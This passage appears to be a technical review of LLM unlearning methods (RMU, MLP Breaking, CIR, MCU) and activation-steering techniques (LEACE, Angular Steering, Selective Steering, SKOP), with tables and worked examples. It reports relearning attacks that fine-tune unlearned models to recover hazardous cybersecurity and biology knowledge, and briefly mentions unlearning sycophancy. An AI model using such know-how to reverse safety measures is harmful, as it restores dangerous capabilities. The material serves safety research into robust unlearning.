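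The results for different values of K, the number of directions removed, are less reassuring. On cybersecurity, removing two directions worked almost as well as removing 32. On biology, removing two raised accuracy after relearning to 36.7%, well above the result without MCU, while removing four lowered it to 24.3%. Xiao and colleagues report no error bars, so differences of a few points may be noise.

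### RMU and MLP Breaking with each filter

The table gives the cybersecurity results on Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 57.6% on these questions and 65.1% on MMLU.

| Forget loss | Filter | MMLU | Rise in WikiText loss | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | None | 52.8% | 20.7% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU | MCU | 49.3% | 20.2% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU | CIR | 64.1% | 0.6% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
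| RMU | CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 0.6% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | None | 61.8% | 13.2% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking | MCU | 60.4% | 10.5% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking | CIR | 65.0% | 0.1% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking | CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 0.1% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Without a filter, unlearning with MLP Breaking and with RMU is about equally easy to reverse, and the two losses differ mainly in MMLU accuracy. Adding the CIR filter lowers accuracy after relearning by 18.6 points for MLP Breaking but only 4.1 for RMU. RMU with CIR also disrupted WikiText performance more, so a looser disruption budget for MLP Breaking does not explain the gap.

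CIR may work poorly with RMU because RMU pulls every token toward the same target, cu. When the target is long, the average gradient points mostly along u. CIR subtracts the component along that average, which would leave little of the pull toward the target. MLP Breaking's gradient follows h0, which differs from token to token, so CIR removes less of it.

The comparison still does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the two methods act on different activations and Xiao and colleagues chose a separate stopping threshold for each.

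MCU alone helps only slightly. It restricts the gradient of the loss but leaves the incoming activation unfiltered, so the weight update still affects every token with a similar input. CIR filters both, which probably explains why it helps much more.

Some of MCU's apparent benefit on top of CIR comes from a difference in accuracy before relearning. Unlearning with MLP Breaking and CIR ended at 20.2% accuracy, below guessing. Adding MCU raised that endpoint to 25.9%, which makes the rise during relearning look smaller. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared checkpoints with almost equal accuracy, about 23.6% and 23.9%. Relearning then raised accuracy to 38.9% without MCU and 32.6% with it, so most of the advantage remained. Reaching the same accuracy took about twice as many steps with MCU.

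The cybersecurity pattern does not hold on the other two forget sets. These are the accuracies after relearning:

| Filter | Biology, RMU | Biology, MLP Breaking | Years, RMU | Years, MLP Breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 58.8% | 64.3% | 51.5% |
| MCU | 48.7% | 57.5% | 54.9% | 49.5% |
| CIR | 47.6% | 29.7% | 37.4% | 39.4% |
| CIR and MCU | 39.5% | 26.4% | 33.7% | 30.9% |

On biology, RMU is 9 points more robust than MLP Breaking without a filter, but less robust with CIR. On Years, MLP Breaking is clearly more robust without a filter, while with CIR the two losses are within two points of each other. RMU disrupts the model far more in that case, with MMLU accuracy at 57.1% compared with 64.6% for MLP Breaking. With both filters, MLP Breaking resists relearning better on all three sets.

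Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is sometimes a better addition to CIR than MCU. SAM computes each update at slightly perturbed weights so that the result is less sensitive to later changes. On cybersecurity, it lowered MLP Breaking with CIR to 28.5%, compared with 31.6% with MCU, but it did worse than MCU on the other two sets. The results for MLP Breaking with SAM but no CIR are identical on cybersecurity and Years in all five columns, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error.

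Xiao and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's MLP activations on the relearning facts, which requires the attacker to have the original model. On cybersecurity, this attack raised accuracy to 35.8% with CIR and 28.7% with both filters, and was no stronger than ordinary fine-tuning.

MLP Breaking with CIR also worked on Gemma2-9B. Accuracy on cybersecurity after relearning was 30.3%, or 24.3% with MCU. This suggests that MLP Breaking can do more than shrink activations, because Gemma 2's extra normalisation would largely cancel any shrinking.

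### Unlearning tendencies

Sondej and Yang expect frequency to be a poor criterion for filtering representations when the aim is to remove a tendency, such as deceptiveness, rather than a fact. The representations behind a tendency may be common across texts, so CIR could filter out the ones it should change.

Sondej and colleagues tried RepSelect on sycophancy and on answers that encourage animal abuse. They first trained a temporary adapter to bring out the unwanted behaviour, computed the filtered update with the adapter active, and then discarded the adapter. Leaving it out made almost no difference on WMDP but reduced the gain by 14–66% on these two tendencies and on facts about famous people.

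RepSelect still beat the baselines, but its effect on tendencies was smaller. After relearning, the probability per token of a harmful answer about animals was about 13% lower than without unlearning, compared with a 77% reduction for the correct answers on biology in Llama-3.1-8B. The reduction compounds over a long answer, so the probability of a particular 50-token answer would fall to about a thousandth of what it was without unlearning. But this does not rule out the many other harmful answers a model can give.

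## Adding, projecting and rotating activations at inference time

Fine-tuning usually changes an activation's angle and length together. For example, training with a cosine loss can also make activations much longer. With steering, researchers can change the angle and length separately and see which change harms the model's text.

### Three operations on one activation

Let v be a vector of length 1 that represents some concept. The three basic operations replace h with one of the following:

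- h + αv, which adds a vector.
- h − (h · v)v, which removes the projection of h on v.
- |h| (γv + √(1 − γ²) w), which rotates h at fixed length.

In the third formula, γ is the desired cosine between the edited activation and v, and w is the component of h orthogonal to v, scaled to length 1. The table shows the result of each operation for h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0).

| Operation | Result | Norm | Angle to v |
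|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 5 | 53.1° |
| Add 3v | (6, 4) | 7.2 | 33.7° |
| Remove the projection | (0, 4) | 4 | 90° |
| Rotate to a cosine of 0.8 | (4, 3) | 5 | 36.9° |

Addition changes both the angle and the length. Removing the projection shortens any activation that is not perpendicular to v. Rotation keeps the length, but only by shrinking the part of h that is perpendicular to v. In this example, rotation reduces the second entry from 4 to 3, while addition leaves it at 4.

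Normalisation removes some of these differences from the next layer's input. Once scaled to length 5, (6, 4) is the same vector as h rotated to 33.7°. Vu and Nguyen therefore treat addition as a rotation of less than 180°, and removing the projection as a rotation to 90°. The equivalence holds only for the next layer's input, because the residual stream keeps the new length.

### Why one coefficient affects tokens differently

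Adding 3v turns (3, 4) by 19.4° and lengthens it from 5 to 7.2. It turns (30, 40), which points the same way but is ten times as long, by only 2.7°. It turns (−3, 4) by 36.9° and shortens it from 5 to 4, because that activation partly points against v. In general,

|h + αv|² = |h|² + α² + 2α(h · v),

so adding a positive amount of v shortens any activation for which h · v is below −α/2.

Activation norms vary between tokens and grow with depth, so a coefficient that works at one layer or for one model may be far too large or too small for another. Aparin and Gaintseva had to search a much wider range of coefficients for Gemma than for the other models. After they tuned α so that the average cosine with v hit a target, the cosines of individual tokens still varied widely around it.

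They also derived the coefficient that gives every token the same cosine γ. If c is the token's current cosine with v, then

α = |h| (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c).

With a target of 0.8, this gives α = 2.33 for (3, 4) and α = 23.3 for (30, 40). The resulting activation has length |h|√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²). An activation that starts at a right angle to v therefore gets 5% longer to reach a cosine of 0.3, 15% longer for 0.5 and 40% longer for 0.7.

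### Moving activations as little as possible

Projecting out one direction may leave the concept readable from others, and may move activations further than necessary. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) derives the smallest edit that removes everything a linear classifier could use to detect the concept.

They first proved when such a classifier is no better than a constant guess: exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. In terms of dot products, the average of h · u must then be the same for text with and without the concept, whatever the direction u. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), looks for an edited activation r(h), a linear function of h plus a constant, that satisfies this condition and minimises

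average of |r(h) − h|².

LEACE keeps the squared distance between the original and edited activations as small as possible, whereas RMU used squared distance to measure progress toward a target. The LEACE solution also minimises every other distance that comes from an inner product, including Euclidean distance after stretching the axes. LEACE therefore avoids the problem that angles and distances depend on the choice of coordinates.

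For two classes, let δ be the difference between their average activations, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. If Σ is invertible, the solution is

r(h) = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ.

LEACE thus moves each activation only along δ, but the distance depends on the other entries. Suppose δ lies along the first axis, the overall average is zero, both entries have variance 4 and their covariance is 2. Ordinary projection turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). LEACE turns it into (2, 4), because the best linear prediction of the first entry from the second is half the second entry. The second entry has the same average in both classes, so a linear classifier learns nothing from the replacement.

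Some activations move further than they would under projection. For example, (3, −4) moves a distance of 5, to (−2, −4), whereas projection would move it 3. But the average squared distance is 3, compared with 4 under projection.

To test whether smaller edits do less damage, Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of seven language models. They compared LEACE with SAL, a similar method that doesn't adjust for correlations between entries of the activations. In LLaMA-7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models.

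Some of the remaining damage is expected, since models need part-of-speech information to predict text. But Pythia-6.9B ended at 3.57 bits per byte, worse than the 2.66 from guessing by token frequency alone. This shows that making the smallest possible edit at each layer can still ruin the model when every layer is edited.

### What the LEACE guarantee leaves out

LEACE does not control the activation's length, which falls from 5 to 4.5 for (3, 4) in the example. Its guarantee also covers only linear classifiers, while the MLPs that take the edited activation as input are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear classifier from detecting the concept without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

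*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the guarantee holds for the data used to compute the averages and covariances, but not automatically for new data, and that an erased concept can remain readable within subgroups. In the paper's medical example, the task is to diagnose a collapsed lung from chest X-rays, and the concept to erase is the presence of a chest tube.

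Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have the diagnosis, compared with 20% of those without one. After erasure, the averages along one direction might be:

| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis | 0 | 1 |
| Diagnosis | −1.67 | −0.67 |

Patients with and without a tube then both average −0.33 overall, so the condition holds in this direction. But within each diagnosis, patients with a tube still average 1 higher than those without.

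He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the concept and the task are statistically associated, because no edit can then equalise the averages both overall and within each task group while keeping any linear signal for the task. They found leakage within groups after LEACE in all four image models they tested on pairs of facial attributes. On chest X-rays, a variant that equalises averages within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost task accuracy.

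The experiments used image models, but the proof doesn't depend on the kind of data. The same conflict could arise in erasing dangerous virology from a language model, because such text is strongly associated with ordinary biology.

### The case for keeping length fixed

Vu and Nguyen developed *Angular Steering*, which rotates activations in a fixed plane. Let b₁ and b₂ be two vectors of length 1 at right angles that span the plane, and let p be the projection of h onto it. Rotating to a target angle θ gives

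h′ = h − p + |p| (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂).

The first vector, b₁, represents the behaviour to be steered. The second comes from how estimates of that direction vary across layers.

For h = (3, 4, 12), with the plane along the first two axes, p is (3, 4, 0) and has length 5. Rotating to θ = 0 gives (5, 0, 12). The norm stays 13 and the third entry stays 12. The cosine with b₁ rises from 0.23 to only 0.38, because most of this activation lies outside the plane. The earlier rotation formula could bring h to any cosine with b₁, but raising the cosine would shrink the third entry.

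They argue for keeping the norm fixed because RMSNorm discards length before each layer. If direction carries the representation, a method can control direction alone. The operator then chooses an angle, which means the same at every layer, instead of a coefficient that needs retuning as the residual stream gets longer. They also argue that a rotation confined to two dimensions should interfere less with other features than addition, which changes only one dimension but leads normalisation to rescale all the others.

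Angular Steering edits the normalised input to each attention and MLP layer, not the residual stream directly. The length of the vector matters more at this point because nothing rescales it before the layer uses it. Keeping the norm fixed is sensible here, but this does not imply that residual-stream edits should keep it fixed too.

In Vu and Nguyen's tests, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent at every angle around the circle. Two 3B models often produced incoherent text across a wide range of angles, and the perplexity of Qwen2.5-3B's text stayed well above normal over more than half the circle. Keeping the norm fixed is therefore not enough to keep text coherent. Vu and Nguyen attribute the incoherence to several features sharing the steering plane in small models. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations with a positive projection on b₁, kept perplexity closer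 to normal.

### Does Angular Steering preserve norms?

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) attribute the incoherence to an implementation flaw. They claim that the formula above does not preserve norms, even at θ = 0, unless the projection p already points along b₁.

The formula as both papers print it does preserve norms. The part outside the plane, h − p, is unchanged, and the new part inside the plane has length |p|. Since the two are at right angles,

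|h′|² = |h − p|² + |p|² = |h|².

Dang and Ngo give the condition under which θ = 0 leaves the activation unchanged. The vector (3, 4, 12) does not meet it and becomes (5, 0, 12), which has the same length. The formula preserves norms, but code could still distort them if b₁ and b₂ were not exactly perpendicular or if rounding errors built up.

Dang and Ngo's replacement turns every activation by the same angle instead of moving it to the same target angle. Turning (3, 4, 12) by 90° in the plane of the first two coordinates gives (−4, 3, 12), which also has norm 13. Both methods preserve the norm, so they differ only in the direction of the edited activations. With a target of θ = 0, the in-plane parts (3, 4) and (4, 3) both become (5, 0), which erases the difference between them. Turning both by 90° gives (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), which remain distinct. The information lost by moving activations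 to a target angle might explain some of the incoherence that Dang and Ngo attribute to norms.

*Selective Steering* also acts only on layers where the average projections of two contrasting prompt sets onto the steering direction have opposite signs. In eight models from three families, the perplexity of the generated text did not exceed the paper's threshold of 2.0 at any angle. Both versions of Angular Steering often exceeded it, particularly in the smaller models. On 100 mathematics questions, Gemma-2-2B scored 70% without steering and 69% with Selective Steering at its strongest setting. It scored 0% with Angular Steering and 8% with the adaptive version.

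These are large improvements in text quality, but they are weak evidence about the effect of norms, because the method changes both the rotation and the choice of layers. Dang and Ngo report that both parts are essential. Comparing only the two rotation formulas would test a fixed turn against a fixed target, not the effect of the norm, which is the same in both. Two of the baselines, plain addition and non-adaptive Angular Steering, have identical scores on all five benchmarks in six of the eight models, which would be surprising for two separate operations.

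### Six operations at matched angles

Aparin and Gaintseva designed their experiments to separate angle from length. They compared six operations, shown here for h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0).

| Operation | Setting | Result | Norm | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | α = 3 | (6, 4) | 7.2 | 0.83 |
| Rescaled addition | α = 3, then back to original norm | (4.2, 2.8) | 5 | 0.83 |
| Matched addition | α chosen to reach 0.8 | (5.3, 4) | 6.7 | 0.80 |
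| Rotation to a target | Cosine of 0.8 | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.80 |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | 20° | (4.2, 2.7) | 5 | 0.84 |
| Rotation with norm scaling | Cosine of 0.8, 20% longer | (4.8, 3.6) | 6 | 0.80 |

The steering experiments used the same seven models and four datasets as the classifier experiments, and steered toward truthfulness, positive sentiment or non-toxic text. The edit changed every token's activation in the residual stream three quarters of the way through the model. The measures of side effects were perplexity on 200 WikiText passages and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

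Matched addition and rotation to a target give an activation the same direction, so any difference in their results must come from its length. At low target cosines, the two methods performed about equally well. At high target cosines, rotation raised perplexity far more and substantially reduced MMLU accuracy, while matched addition often preserved both fluency and accuracy better. Aparin and Gaintseva plot the MMLU results but do not give an average difference. With 300 questions, a score near 65% has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so small gaps could be due to chance.

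The last experiment rotated activations to a target cosine and then multiplied their norm by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. The table shows the average perplexity relative to the unsteered model, then the percentage-point change in the measure that steering was meant to improve.

| Target cosine | Perplexity, original norm | Perplexity, 20% longer | Steering effect, original norm | Steering effect, 20% longer |
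|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10× | 1.12× | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71× | 1.69× | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98× | 6.21× | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8× | 83.5× | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, activations 20% longer than the original gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 test runs, on average 1.8 times lower than at the original norm. The steering effect differed by at most 2.5 points across the four norms. This is strong evidence that keeping the norm fixed can make an edit more harmful.

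The factor of 1.8 has limited practical benefit. Even the better result is over 80 times the normal perplexity, so the model predicts ordinary text extremely badly. There is also little reason to steer as hard as 0.7, because the steering effect is weaker there than at 0.5 or 0.3. Steering at 0.3 gives most of the available effect with only a 70% rise in perplexity, and the extra length hardly matters at that strength.

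The best norm is unknown, since 1.2 was the largest multiplier tested. If an activation starts at a right angle to v, matched addition lengthens it by about 40% to reach a target cosine of 0.7 with v.

The averages also depend heavily on Llama-3.1-70B, which accounts for over 40% of each average if all seven models count equally. At a target of 0.7, its perplexity was 453 times normal at the original norm and 282 times normal when activations were 20% longer. But longer activations did better in every run, so the direction of the result does not depend on this model.

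### Why a longer activation might help

Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that an activation's norm partly determines how much information it can represent. If so, strong steering at a fixed norm would use up capacity that the model needs for context, and increasing the norm would restore some of it. They do not test this directly.

The arithmetic partly supports this. Rotating an activation from a right angle with v to a cosine of 0.7 with v shrinks its component orthogonal to v to 71% of its original size. Lengthening the rotated activation by 20% brings that component back to 86%, while matched addition leaves it unchanged.

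But the next layer cannot use this extra room, because normalisation gives it the same input at every norm. The layers after the edit receive a heavily altered input, so their outputs are probably disturbed. Each output rotates the residual stream less when the stream's norm is larger, so extra length may help mainly by reducing the effect of these disturbed outputs. Nobody has tested this explanation either.

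Neither explanation easily accounts for the comparison between plain and rescaled addition. These two operations also give activations the same direction and differ only in length, yet their steering effects and perplexities were similar at every strength. At an average cosine of 0.7, rescaling should shorten activations by about the difference in length between rotation and matched addition. If extra length always protected fluency, rescaling should have clearly harmed it.

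This may be because the two pairs spread the turning differently across tokens. Adding a fixed vector hardly turns the first token's activation, which can be far longer than the others in Llama and Qwen. Rotation to a target turns it as far as any other token's. Since later tokens attend heavily to the first one, turning it might do a lot of damage, and length could then matter more. Leaving the first token unsteered would be an easy way to test this.

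How the rotation is distributed across tokens clearly affects perplexity. Fixed-angle rotation and rescaled addition both preserve each token's norm, and Aparin and Gaintseva tuned them to the same average cosine. At high target cosines, fixed-angle rotation raised perplexity much more than rescaled addition did.

They also tested edits that keep the activation's norm and its cosine with v fixed but rotate the rest of it. A rotation of about 6° raised perplexity by 5–6%, and about 11° raised it by 22–23%. Rotating the rest toward directions along which activations normally vary a lot did more damage than rotating it toward random ones. Controlling an activation's length and its angle to one concept therefore doesn't control other directions that the model's behaviour depends on.

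### Side effects through attention

Some of those directions matter because they determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. In each attention head, the current token has a vector called a *query* and every token it can attend to has one called a *key*. The head scores token j by the dot product

s_j = q · k_j / √d,

where d is the number of entries in q. A softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1.

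Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering that adds a vector λr to the query. This changes the gap between the scores of tokens a and b by

λ r · (k_a − k_b) / √d.

r changes the attention weights unless it raises every score by the same amount. With two tokens whose scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring token gets 88% of the head's attention. If steering makes the scores equal, each token gets 50%.

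In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80% of a head's attention in contexts averaging about 250 tokens. Steering often moved attention from these *focus tokens* to the rest, and this effect grew with λ. In one mathematics problem, the steered model's output stated that the price of a pizza was missing, although the prompt included it. A steered model can produce fluent text and still fail to use its context, so perplexity on ordinary text may not reveal the problem.

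Preventing every shift in attention does not work, because the shifts also produce the steering effect. When Luo and colleagues removed from r the directions that held just 20% of the variance in the keys, most of the effect disappeared. Their method, SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections), is more selective:

1. Run ordinary tasks through the model and identify the focus tokens for each head.
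2. Collect the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of other tokens.
3. Find the leading directions of these differences, enough to account for 90% of their total squared length.
4. Remove the projection of r on those directions, but only in the 20% of heads where r would disturb the score gaps most.

SKOP thus projects the steering vector rather than the activation. Attention can still move among the focus tokens, and Luo and colleagues think this is why most of the steering effect remains.

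The table gives results for steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first column is a score for truthful and informative answers. The other columns give accuracy on tasks that steering should not affect, averaged over four steering targets.

| Method | Truthfulness | Science questions | Everyday reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 66.3% | 70.5% | 75.2% |
| Addition to the residual stream | 76.8 | 25.0% | 27.5% | 14.0% |
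| Angular Steering | 56.9 | 59.2% | 59.7% | 60.5% |
| Addition to the query | 66.1 | 34.2% | 38.3% | 22.5% |
| Addition to the query with SKOP | 65.9 | 65.0% | 65.2% | 66.6% |

Removing a few directions from the query vector barely reduced truthfulness and restored 44 points of mathematics accuracy. The last two rows are the most informative because they differ mainly in the projection and have nearly the same steering effect. Excess steering strength therefore cannot explain the damage in the fourth row. The projection also kept most of the length of r, so the gain probably does not come from a shorter steering vector. Comparisons with the other rows are less clear because those methods steer in different places and with different strengths.

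This is good evidence that disturbed attention causes much of the damage when researchers steer queries. It doesn't show how much attention contributes to the damage when they edit the residual stream, where one change affects queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together. Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Steering did more damage in longer contexts. In a test where the model had to find a fact hidden among distracting passages, accuracy with query steering was 99.5% at 1,000 tokens but 72.6% at 16,000. At 16,000 tokens, the unsteered model scored 97.8%, and the model steered with SKOP scored 88.2%. The steering was meant to make the model follow an instruction to put its answers in quotation marks. Compliance at 16,000 tokens was 36.4% without SKOP and 71.6% with it. Benchmarks with short contexts could therefore miss much of the harm that steering does to attention.
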